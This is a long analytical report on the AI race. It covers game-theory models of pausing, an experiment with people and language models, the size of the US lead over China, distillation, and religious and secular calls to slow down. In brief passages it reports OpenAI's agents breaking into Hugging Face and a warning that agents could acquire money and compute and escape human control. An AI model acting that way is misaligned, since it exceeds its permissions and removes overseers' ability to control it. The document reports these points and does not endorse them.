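That recommendation seems to contradict *Racing to the Precipice*, where information makes the race more dangerous. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how close the race is and then choose only once, so a team that is behind cuts corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond when a rival speeds up, which gives the rival a reason not to. Information about who is ahead could still be harmful in a real race, even if information about who is speeding up is helpful.

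Companies can hold back and still endanger the public. Fudenberg and Koh show that in part of the middle region, including the worked example at a hazard of 0.10, both firms can earn more by taking turns developing beyond the threshold than by pacing. The firms in the model care only about profits, so they accept some danger to everyone else if doing so raises their profits. If they also counted the harm to society, pacing would be easier to sustain.

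Their model is more optimistic than Gan's mainly because its firms can react to each other. It also has only two firms, and both know the hazard and the exact safety threshold, while real labs know neither.

### When would a country choose to pause?

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China, but governments also care about military power and dominance over each other. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND report, Abraham, Kavner and Moon model two countries that each choose between a normal pace and a faster one with less work on reducing risk. If the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risks, both tend to accelerate. If the risks outweigh the advantage, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. The model assumes that exactly one country will develop AGI, so neither can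 prevent its development.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interests. Each of two states either races, accepting a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its system fully safe, which costs it speed. Four variables decide what each state prefers:

| Variable | Meaning |
|---|---|
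| Capability gap | How far one state is ahead, which affects its chance of winning |
| Winner's advantage (W) | 0 if the loser shares fully in the benefits, 1 if the winner takes everything |
| Cost of uncontrolled superintelligence (C) | How bad a catastrophe is, compared with a safe win worth 1 |
| Technological uncertainty (σ) | How unsure the states are about what building superintelligence requires |

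A state that loses without a catastrophe gets 1 − W, and a catastrophe gives both states −C. One of the states still wins in the end, so pausing in this model isn't a permanent ban.

Suppose the states are level, the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1. Under Roussel and colleagues' formulas, both states race if C is below about 1.6. If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in an assurance game, where each will pause if it trusts the other to pause. If C is above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

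A smaller prize makes restraint easier. If W falls to 0.7, mutual restraint becomes possible once C reaches about 0.8 and is the only stable outcome once C reaches 5.9. Greater technological uncertainty has a similar effect, because cutting corners is then less likely to decide who wins. With σ at 0.2 and W at 1, the thresholds for C are 0.8 and 2.2.

An unequal race can produce a fourth result, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". Suppose one state has a 90% chance of winning when both make the same choice. If C is between about 1.0 and 3.7, the leader prefers to pause whatever its rival does, and the laggard responds by racing. Above 3.7, both pause. The laggard therefore needs more reason for caution than it would in an even race, where a C of 1.6 could be enough.

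Whether rivals can hold back without an agreement depends largely on whether governments' actual values are above these thresholds. With W set to 1, C is the harm of a catastrophe relative to the difference between winning and losing. Treasury Secretary Bessent's remark that there is "no day after tomorrow if China wins" implies a C near zero, since a government that sees defeat as the end of everything has little more to fear from a catastrophe. Someone who thinks people could live tolerably under a rival's dominance, but not after losing control of AI, would put C much higher.

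Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more worried. They cite open letters from researchers, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the safety institutes that several countries founded in 2023 and 2024. This is fairly weak evidence of what the two most important governments would sacrifice to avoid a catastrophe. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and a government gives up far less by founding a safety institute than it would by pausing.

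Governments may also become more willing to hold back as danger accumulates during a race. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

### How people play the game

All these models assume that players calculate their interests correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people actually behave. The experiment recruited participants online and paired them up as rival companies, and 340 people completed it.

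In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Choosing Safe moved a player forward one step, and choosing Unsafe moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. Against a Safe opponent it earned 2.4 points, compared with 1 for Safe, and against an Unsafe opponent it earned 2, compared with 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points.

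Players who won or tied then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned. Its probability was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe half the time therefore had a 30% chance of losing everything.

The data didn't support the main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk, measured with a separate task, didn't predict how often they chose Unsafe. Players in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe somewhat more often. One caption says the opposite, but the paper's regression results support this finding.

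The paper's main findings come from a search for other patterns after those predictions failed. The clearest finding is that players copied each other. In one regression, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. A second analysis, which allowed for differences between pairs, found a smaller and less certain effect.

The evidence that falling behind causes recklessness, as the paper's title suggests, is weaker than the evidence that recklessness spreads between rivals. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often only in some versions of the analysis, mainly after rounds in which both players had chosen Safe. The pattern tended to disappear or reverse after they had chosen Unsafe themselves.

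A reckless player in this game also risked only their own winnings, so the experiment can't show whether people would hold back to avoid a catastrophe that hurts everyone.

Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population in which successful strategies spread. With strong competition between strategies, the simulation predicts Unsafe play about 98% of the time when the maximum risk is 60%, but 2% when it is 90%. Real players behaved almost identically at both risk levels. The simulation matched their behaviour better when the researchers added a lot of randomness, which suggests that sharp cutoffs like those in the theoretical models may be much more gradual in practice.

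### How language models play it

In August 2026, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, repeated the game with seven language models, each playing 60 times across the three levels of risk. Fernández Domingos and Han were among the researchers. The table shows how often some of the models chose Unsafe in the first five rounds, compared with the people in the original experiment:

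| Player | Share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano's average is close to the human one, but different strategies can produce similar averages. People used a wide variety of strategies, while most of the models repeated a few. The two Claude models, for instance, nearly always began with both players choosing Safe. When Pham and colleagues grouped similar games, they found 11 common patterns. The human games included all 11, but 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three.

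A low rate of Unsafe choices doesn't prove that a model is cautious, because it may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this understanding in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model that wasn't one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the state of the game from its history only 37% of the time and expected payoffs only 17% of the time. Giving it the calculations for each round raised its share of Unsafe choices from 52% to 61%. In another test, its play changed when the researchers swapped the letters that stood for Safe and Unsafe.

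In races with three to five players, falling behind had no consistent effect either. When the prompt didn't describe a character for GPT-5-nano, it chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. When the prompt described it as a company executive with a high tolerance for risk, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%).

These results are a reason not to use language models to predict how people or governments would behave in a race. They could matter more directly if companies or governments asked AI systems for advice on such decisions, because the advice might depend on the model and the wording of the question.

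### What the models leave out

In most of the theoretical models, both sides see the same danger. Suppose instead that in the two simple games above, A believes the chance of catastrophe is 20% and B believes it is 5%. B races whatever A does. If A knows this, it races too, although it would have held back if B had been equally worried. The more optimistic side therefore decides the outcome for both. Evidence that convinces only A changes nothing, but raising B's estimate from 5% to 10% would make mutual restraint possible.

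Rivals can also misjudge each other. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments could look at the same evidence and disagree about who is ahead or whether one of them has sped up.

Such mistakes are dangerous when restraint depends on the threat of retaliation. In Fudenberg and Koh's model with hidden progress, a firm that sees its rival break the agreed pace may respond by racing forever. This threat works in the model because neither firm ever misreads the other. If there were a 5% chance of a false alarm each year, two honest rivals would have only a 60% chance of going ten years without a race. They could forgive a first offence, but that would give a rival that meant to cheat longer to build a lead.

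Governments also have competing interests within them. Roussel and colleagues note that a US administration has to compete for votes every few years, which can make short-term gains more attractive than a policy that would serve the country better in the long run. A president who slows AI down may have to answer for lost growth at the next election, while voters would never see the catastrophe that the delay prevented. A company's board, investors and researchers can also want different things. A rival that watches only the final decisions may not be able to tell whether the other side's restraint will survive a change of leader.

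## Would the United States lose its lead over China if it slowed down?

The usual objection to an American slowdown is that China would carry on and take the lead. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that the United States would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium on AI development, according to *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. 80,000 Hours reports that David Sacks has put the American lead at "six to nine months" and concluded that "every month counts". Dario Amodei wants to slow down but accepts part of the objection. In a passage that Qian quotes, he writes that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead.

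Whether the United States would lose its lead by slowing down depends on how long the lead is and how fast Chinese labs could advance without newer American models to learn from.

### Measuring the lead

From 2023 to the end of 2025, the best Chinese AI models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, according to Epoch AI. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. Epoch measures how much earlier an American model had reached the best Chinese model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale.

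Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a shorter lag of 4.4 months, but it compares closed models with open-weight ones. It uses METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a person. The best closed model could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open one could. Closed models were doubling their task length every 5.5 months, so the lag is log₂(1.74) × 5.5, or 4.4 months. This roughly compares the United States with China, because the best closed models are American and the best open ones are Chinese, but it leaves out China's closed models.

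The Stanford AI Index, an annual review of the field, put the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7% in 2026. Converting that gap in scores into a lead in time requires knowing how fast scores are rising. It would be a year's lead if American models took a year to improve by 2.7%, but only a month's if they took a month. The gap also varies with the test. Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6%, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. On another index in November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, a gap of 28%.

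Government testers have tended to find longer lags than Mozilla did. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro to be about eight months behind, and that the model did worse in the centre's private tests than in DeepSeek's own report. But the newest figure is much shorter. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind.

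A lead measured in months can also shrink while the gap in capability stays the same. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that open-weight models had been four months, or 8 index points, behind closed ones since January. At the frontier's average pace since September 2024, which Epoch AI puts at 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would take about seven months to build up. It took only four, probably because the frontier was moving faster than usual.

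All these measures show how long ago American models were as good as Chinese ones are now. The figure that matters most for a slowdown is how long Chinese developers will need to reach today's American frontier. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that this is a separate and harder question, because the answer depends on their future chips, staff and methods.

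Comparing release dates also understates the American lead. Anthropic and OpenAI often use their most capable models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. A December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk adds two months for this, which would make the true lead about nine months.

### Why the lead isn't longer

Seven months is a surprisingly short lead given how much more compute American labs have. The Institute for Progress estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, including what the Chinese labs rent abroad, according to ChinaTalk. Judging by how capability has grown with compute in the past, that alone should put the American labs about 13 months ahead. The institute estimates, based partly on experiments by DeepSeek, that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months. 80,000 Hours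 compares the effect of distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft similarly concludes that the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

The institute's result depends heavily on the 16-fold figure. The United States as a whole has only about five times as much high-end AI compute as China, based on the Federal Reserve shares of 74% and 14% cited by Just Security. If a 16-fold advantage gives a 13-month lead, a fivefold advantage gives about 7.5 months. That is roughly the lead Epoch AI observes, which would leave almost nothing to attribute to distillation. The 16-fold figure is more relevant because it compares the labs that train frontier models, not every company with AI chips. Even so, the 6.5-month estimate could easily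 be wrong by several months in either direction.

ChinaTalk suggests that the benefit of following is probably larger than 6.5 months, because distillation is only one way to learn from a leader. It uses the broader term "drafting", from cycling, where a rider behind another faces less wind. A lab that waits a few months can buy the same specialised training data for perhaps a tenth of the price. It can also adopt methods that American labs have already shown to work, learning of them from published research, gossip or spies.

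### The distillation campaigns

In February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, as the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told a Senate committee. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of them, mostly on coding tasks. In September, Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, with Alibaba accounting for 151 million.

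Moonshot denies that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model, which it attributes to changes in the model's architecture, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). When American officials raised the issue in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

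American labs now hide their models' full reasoning, which is especially useful for training, and look for patterns of use that suggest copying. Anthropic also charges for suspicious requests that Claude refuses to answer. It says these measures have reduced the data that distillers collect by 90–99% and may cost it 5–7% of its revenue, according to Hindustan Times. OpenAI says its own testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in under 1%.

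Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the new safeguards, and resellers abroad already offer access to Claude. ChinaTalk points out that hiding the model's reasoning protects its coding skills less well, because customers can still see the code and the steps the model took.

The safeguards against distillation seem to be slowing some Chinese labs. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5 partly because of them, according to a source quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The November chip rule could push the release into 2027. Kyle Chan told VOA that blocking distillation mainly affects post-training, which refines a finished model and produces the smaller updates between flagship releases, while a shortage of compute affects the large pretraining runs that new flagships need.

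### Would Chinese labs slow down too?

Chinese labs are unlikely to choose to slow down just because American labs do. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst, sees the American calls for a slowdown as a way to hold China back. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running", he said of the companies making them, according to Sputnik. But a lab that depends on copying American models may have to slow down anyway. Hindustan Times compares Chinese labs to a water-skier, who can sometimes go faster than the boat towing them but can't overtake it.

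If American labs stopped improving their models today while Chinese labs kept adding compute as before, Chinese labs working alone would need 13 months to match today's American models, on the institute's figures. Distillation has already brought them 6.5 months closer, so they would catch up in 6.5 months if they kept that whole advantage. They probably wouldn't keep all of it, because they would have less left to copy as they got closer. They would therefore need between 6.5 and 13 months, plus about two months to match unreleased models. To move beyond the American models, they would have to pay for the research themselves.

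ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, seems to share this view. He has banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. A Chinese report quoted in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* paraphrased him as saying that copying Claude could close the gap but would make it "difficult to truly surpass". He may also have imposed the ban to avoid trouble with the White House.

Some of the evidence that Chinese companies depend on American models is weaker than it looks. America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that copying explains China's steady lag of a few months better than independent innovation does. But a steady difference in compute would also produce a steady lag, even without copying. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert looked at what the three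 companies in Anthropic's February report had used Claude for and judged the impact "very mixed".

If Chinese labs have made up the missing 6.5 months through their own ingenuity, they wouldn't slow down when American labs did. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, concluded that DeepSeek's innovations were real and some of them "genuinely new", according to Fortune (2025). Chan also told a House committee that efficiency is more central to research at Chinese labs than at American ones.

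ChinaTalk replies that labs with less compute have no obvious reason to find better methods faster, since they can run fewer experiments. Chinese labs also publish many of their best ideas, so American labs can use them too. This is a persuasive argument that labs with more compute discover more, but it doesn't show that Chinese labs would discover little on their own. The delay to GLM-5.5 is more direct evidence of dependence, though it involves only one model and the account of it comes from anonymous sources.

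### Limiting compute or methods

ChinaTalk considers two ways the United States might slow down. One is to restrict what labs put into research, for example by limiting their compute or their use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk concludes that this would use up a large part of the lead but probably not all of it.

A rough calculation shows why. Sixteen is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, so a 16-fold advantage is four doublings. If four doublings are worth 13 months, one is worth 3.25, and

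lead in months = 3.25 × log₂(US compute ÷ Chinese compute) − months regained by distillation

If American labs gave up half their compute, their advantage would fall from 16-fold to eightfold and cost them 3.25 months. The table also shows what would happen if the new safeguards made distillation half as useful:

| Compute that US labs keep | Advantage over Chinese labs | Lead if distillation regains 6.5 months | Lead if it regains 3.25 months |
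|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16-fold | 6.5 months | 9.75 months |
| Half | 8-fold | 3.25 months | 6.5 months |
| A quarter | 4-fold | None | 3.25 months |

Unreleased models might add two months to each figure. By this calculation, American labs could keep their present lead with half their compute if they also halved the benefit of distillation.

The formula assumes logarithmic returns, so each doubling of compute adds the same amount of capability however much compute a lab already has. It also assumes that the two sides otherwise advance at the same pace. Gan's model gives a similar result, a delay of about four months if research compute is halved, but it too assumes diminishing returns. If some abilities appear only above a certain scale, a lab that stayed below it could lose much more than 3.25 months.

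### Delaying releases

Labs could instead keep building models as fast as before but test them for longer before releasing them. ChinaTalk expects this to preserve the true gap and perhaps widen it. If American labs held each model back for another six months, Chinese labs would have to learn from models that were six months older, while American researchers could keep using the new ones.

The lead would still look much smaller. If Chinese labs kept up their pace for a while, the gap between public models could fall from seven months to one, and politicians might conclude that China had caught up. The argument also depends on labs keeping their unreleased models secure, since stealing one would let China catch up sooner.

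Delaying releases would cost American labs sales, but ChinaTalk doesn't expect all of that money to go to their Chinese rivals. Many customers would keep using older American models. Chinese labs would also struggle to serve the rest, since DeepSeek admits it lacks the chips to offer V4 Pro to most customers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. But other companies could run the Chinese open-weight models instead.

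Longer testing protects the public from a dangerous release, but it doesn't slow the growth of capability inside the labs. It therefore wouldn't satisfy people who worry mainly about losing control of a much more powerful system.

### What could make the loss larger

AI that speeds up AI research could make a lead of a few months matter far more. Suppose an American lab builds a model that doubles the speed of its research six months before a Chinese lab does. In those six months, the American lab makes as much progress as it used to make in a year, so the gap in capability is twice as large as it would have been without the speedup. If China built such a model first, it would gain the same benefit. Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028 if they protect their advantage in compute.

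This is the most serious objection to limits on methods. If American labs stopped automating their research and Chinese labs didn't, the formula above would underestimate the loss, perhaps badly. A limit on compute is less risky, because automated researchers also need chips, and American labs would still have eight times as many as Chinese labs after giving up half of theirs.

Leaks in the export controls would also reduce the lead. In the formula, doubling Chinese compute has the same effect as halving American compute. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute. According to Hindustan Times, the Institute for Progress now attributes a fifth of China's compute to smuggling, in addition to the roughly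 one quarter that is rented abroad.

If Chinese labs lost a quarter of their compute, the American lead would grow by about 1.3 months. If they also lost the fifth that is smuggled, the lead would grow by about 2.8 months, nearly enough to offset giving up half of American compute. Enforcement can work. 80,000 Hours reports that China's imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80% after Malaysia began to require permits for AI chip exports. It also notes that Sacks, who said every month counted, pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad. Anyone who opposes a slowdown because it would shorten the lead has the same reason to oppose selling China more chips.

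The length of the slowdown matters too. Qian argues that China's advantages in electricity, and any shift of researchers to China, would make little difference during a short slowdown, while chips are still the bottleneck. They could make more difference over several years. If American labs kept their compute constant while Chinese labs doubled theirs every year, the American compute advantage would fall from 16-fold to fourfold in two years. That would erase the 6.5-month public lead shown in the table. A six-month freeze would shorten the lead by only about 1.6 months.

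The US lead therefore depends heavily on how quickly China can escape its chip shortage. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a slower Chinese strategy called "fast follow", in which China accepts being behind for about ten years while it builds up chip production and uses AI more widely. The United States probably can't prepare for a long slowdown by building a huge lead first. Allen expected even the strictest export controls to give it a lead of two years at most, according to Fortune.

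### What a few months are worth

For businesses, the value of a lead depends on the task. In September 2026, the best open model could do tasks that take a person about seven hours, and the best closed one could do tasks that take about twelve, according to Mozilla's Raffi Krikorian in *Les modèles à poids ouverts chinois n'accusent désormais plus que 4,4 mois*. A company with a ten-hour task would gain from paying for the closed American model, while one with a two-hour task could use either. The delivery company DoorDash already uses Kimi for routine work and Claude Fable for harder problems.

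Ding argues that how widely people use AI may matter more to a whole economy than which country has the best model. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) warns that the spread of China's open models is also helping Chinese labs improve faster. A slowdown at the frontier wouldn't stop American companies from making better use of the models they already have. They would also keep their advantage in computing power, which model scores don't measure. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* compares compute to factory equipment, since a country with fewer production lines can make an equally good product but less of it. Even if China matched the best American model, the United States could run many more copies.

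The lead's clearest military value is in cyber operations. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models are 6–7 months behind closed ones in this field. A joint US–UK government assessment put Kimi K3 about six months behind, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. That gives American defenders about half a year to use a new model to find and fix weaknesses before anyone can download a similar one. Repairs that take four months would fit within a six-month lead but not a three-month one. American agencies could also use the time to attack.

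The US lead gives less protection against uses that don't need the newest model. A drone or planning system that works well with last year's model will still work well when the United States has a better one. Researchers linked to China's military and defence industry have worked on distillation, including ways to avoid detection, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*.

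A lead of a few months would matter far more if the first country to build superintelligence could use it to dominate the others. In that case, losing the lead at the wrong moment could be irreversible, and so could a catastrophe caused by rushing to keep it. An early lead would then be valuable mainly because it could allow more caution near the end of the race. Amodei makes this point when he says a larger lead would give democracies "breathing room" to slow down.

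Qian asked people in Washington how large the lead would have to be before they felt comfortable slowing down, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian concluded from American policy that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better". If the government decided that a three-month lead was enough, a nine-month lead would leave six months to spend on safety. Without such a number, officials can say that the lead is too small to slow down, however far ahead American labs are.

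## What does the moral call to slow down ask for, and what objections does it face?

Religious leaders, scientists and many of the labs' own staff argue that companies and governments have a duty to be careful, as well as interests to protect. A government is considering only those interests when it asks how large a lead it needs before it can slow down. The most prominent religious appeal is *Magnifica Humanitas*, released on 25 May 2026, which is Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, a papal letter setting out Catholic teaching.

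### What the Pope asks for

In paragraph 95, Leo treats control of computing power as a form of power, which makes the ownership of chips and data centres a moral question as well as a commercial one. In paragraph 106, he defends "at times, a slower pace in adopting AI", along with prudence and rigorous evaluation. In paragraph 107, he asks for politics able to slow things down.

In paragraph 110 of his first encyclical, Pope Leo asks the world to "disarm" AI (Catholic News Service, *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*). He wants to free AI from "armed" competition, which he says means "freeing technology from monopolistic control" and opening it to debate, not rejecting it. America Magazine (2026), a Jesuit publication, thinks he also means the word literally, as a call to keep AI from pulling the trigger in war.

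Some news outlets reported a call to slow the development of AI. NTD's headline, *Pope Says Slower Pace of Developing AI Might Be Needed* (2026), is an example, although the article quotes the sentence about adopting AI. Development and adoption can slow separately. A hospital can wait a year to use a diagnostic model while labs keep training at full speed, and a lab can delay its next model while hospitals start using the current one.

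Paragraph 106 therefore doesn't support the headline, but the few paragraphs after it come closer to doing so. To slow things down, politicians would need some power over the labs, and much of the competition Leo wants to end is between developers. He asks for the ability to slow down and for an end to the reasons for racing, which is less specific than asking labs to delay a model. Slower adoption could also slow development indirectly, because Anthropic and its rivals need fast-growing sales to pay for the compute they've ordered.

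Leo's two aims in paragraph 110 can conflict. Breaking up monopolies would add competitors, which makes the race more dangerous in Gan's model. Publishing all the labs' research immediately would serve both aims, because no lab would control the knowledge and, in that model, none would have a reason to race. But it would also help anyone who wanted to misuse the research.

### An AI developer at the Vatican

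At the launch, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah said that every frontier lab, including his own, works under incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing (Olah, 2026, *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*). Labs have to make money and stay at the frontier of research, and they face geopolitical pressure and their own pride and ambition. He thinks many people in the labs sincerely want to do right, but that the incentives will always influence them. He therefore asked for informed critics outside the industry and for "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend".

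Olah's remarks are useful evidence because a co-founder has little reason to tell the public that his company's good intentions aren't enough. But he didn't ask for or promise a slowdown, and a company can welcome criticism without acting on it.

### Three secular appeals

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, published an open letter asking all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter also called for independent regulators, according to *Elon Musk and top AI researchers call for pause*. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to *Anthropic’s Call for A.I. Nonproliferation*, by Sorkin. No leading lab paused, and Elon Musk announced a new lab, xAI, that July.

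The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 asks for a ban on developing superintelligence instead of a pause. The ban would last until there was strong public support for lifting it and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" (quoted in *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*). The signatories included scientists, celebrities, politicians and faith leaders (Nolan, 2025, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*).

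In the third appeal, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of frontier AI companies warn that AI may soon automate AI research and advance faster than people can control. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing that work. Dario Amodei and Olah signed the appeal, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. It had 1,324 signatures by 2 August, according to Willison (2026).

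| Appeal | What it asks for | Who supported it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | At least six months without training anything more powerful than GPT-4 | Over 30,000 people, including Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | Scientists and public figures, including Prince Harry, Richard Branson and Steve Bannon |
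| *Magnifica Humanitas*, May 2026 | Slower adoption at times, politics able to slow things down, and an end to "armed" competition | Pope Leo XIV |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | US support for developing the tools to slow AI research if necessary | Over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies |

The press misread the July letter much as it had misread the encyclical. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) presented the letter as a request to slow down. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter asks only for the ability to slow down, not for a stop or a pause.

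The signatories don't all want to use that ability. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a plan would be better than a panicked response to a crisis.

Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), from the Chinese technology press, contrasts the July letter with the one from 2023, which came mostly from outsiders and had no support from the heads of the leading labs. Support within the labs has probably grown partly because the new request is much easier to accept. A lab that signed in 2023 would have had to stop training immediately, while one whose staff signed in 2026 could carry on as before. The danger had also become more concrete, since OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face only days before the July letter.

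### "Someone worse will build it anyway"

Anthropic made a version of this objection in June 2026, when it wrote that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider discussion that is missing, according to Channel Insider's *Anthropic Calls for AI Pause as Industry Races Ahead*. If a careful lab stops and a careless one takes its place, the same technology is still built, but with less protection.

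The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a similar choice in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, is offered a job in a weapons laboratory. If he refuses, the laboratory will hire someone keener who will work faster. Anyone who looks only at the results should tell George to accept. Williams thought this reasoning left out the special responsibility people have for what they do themselves.

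Even judged only by results, the case for building frontier models is weaker than the case for George taking his job. George helps by working slowly, but a frontier lab that works slowly loses customers and influence, so it has to go about as fast as the rivals it hopes to keep from winning.

A careful lab that joins the race may also make its rivals hurry. Suppose a careless lab on its own would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. A careful lab with a 10% chance joins the race and finishes first half the time. If the careless lab doesn't change its behaviour, the overall risk falls to 15%. If competition makes the careless lab cut corners and raises its risk to 30%, the overall risk returns to 20%.

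Founders of AI labs have acted on this argument several times. Musk and Sam Altman helped found OpenAI in 2015 partly because they didn't want Google to control the most advanced AI. Anthropic's founders then left OpenAI partly over safety, and Musk started xAI as an alternative to Google and OpenAI. The founders may all have been sincere, but they added three competitors to the race.

Contrary to the objection, one lab's restraint can make a difference even if its rivals keep racing. In Gan's model it makes a catastrophe less likely, and a leading lab that slowed down would probably also slow the followers that learn from its models. The objection is stronger for a lab that is much more careful than its rivals and has little effect on their speed. A lab that relies on it should therefore be able to show that it meets both conditions, and its rivals' managers probably believe the same about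 their own labs.

### A government's first duty is security

A pope can ask people to accept risks for the sake of others, but a government would be accepting those risks for millions of citizens who may not agree. If a rival could use better AI to break into power grids or win a war, a president who slowed down on principle would be risking other people's safety. The Catholic Church accepts much of this reasoning. Its *Catechism* teaches that defending people can be a "grave duty" for those responsible for their lives.

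The same duty covers dangers from a country's own companies. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has warned that AI agents could earn money, buy computing power and spread beyond human control. He wrote that a real loss of control "is entirely possible if we do not act", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The article also reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called racing at all costs absurd. Citizens are no safer if their own country's AI causes the catastrophe, so a government has to compare the risk of falling behind with the risk of going too fast.

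That comparison gives a government a good reason to reject a long slowdown that no rival joins, but much less reason to reject an agreement, since a country that slows down along with its rivals needn't lose its lead. It also doesn't rule out a short slowdown, since a freeze of a few months would probably use up only part of the American lead.

Leo discusses political realism and diplomacy in the encyclical's fifth chapter, and he also addressed the charge of naivety at the launch. In *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV*, Leo XIV (2026) said of the "civilization of love", a phrase from Pope Paul VI, "It is not a naïve dream. It is a direction." He compared disarming AI to the Church's long work for nuclear disarmament, but acknowledged that the Church has no technical answers.

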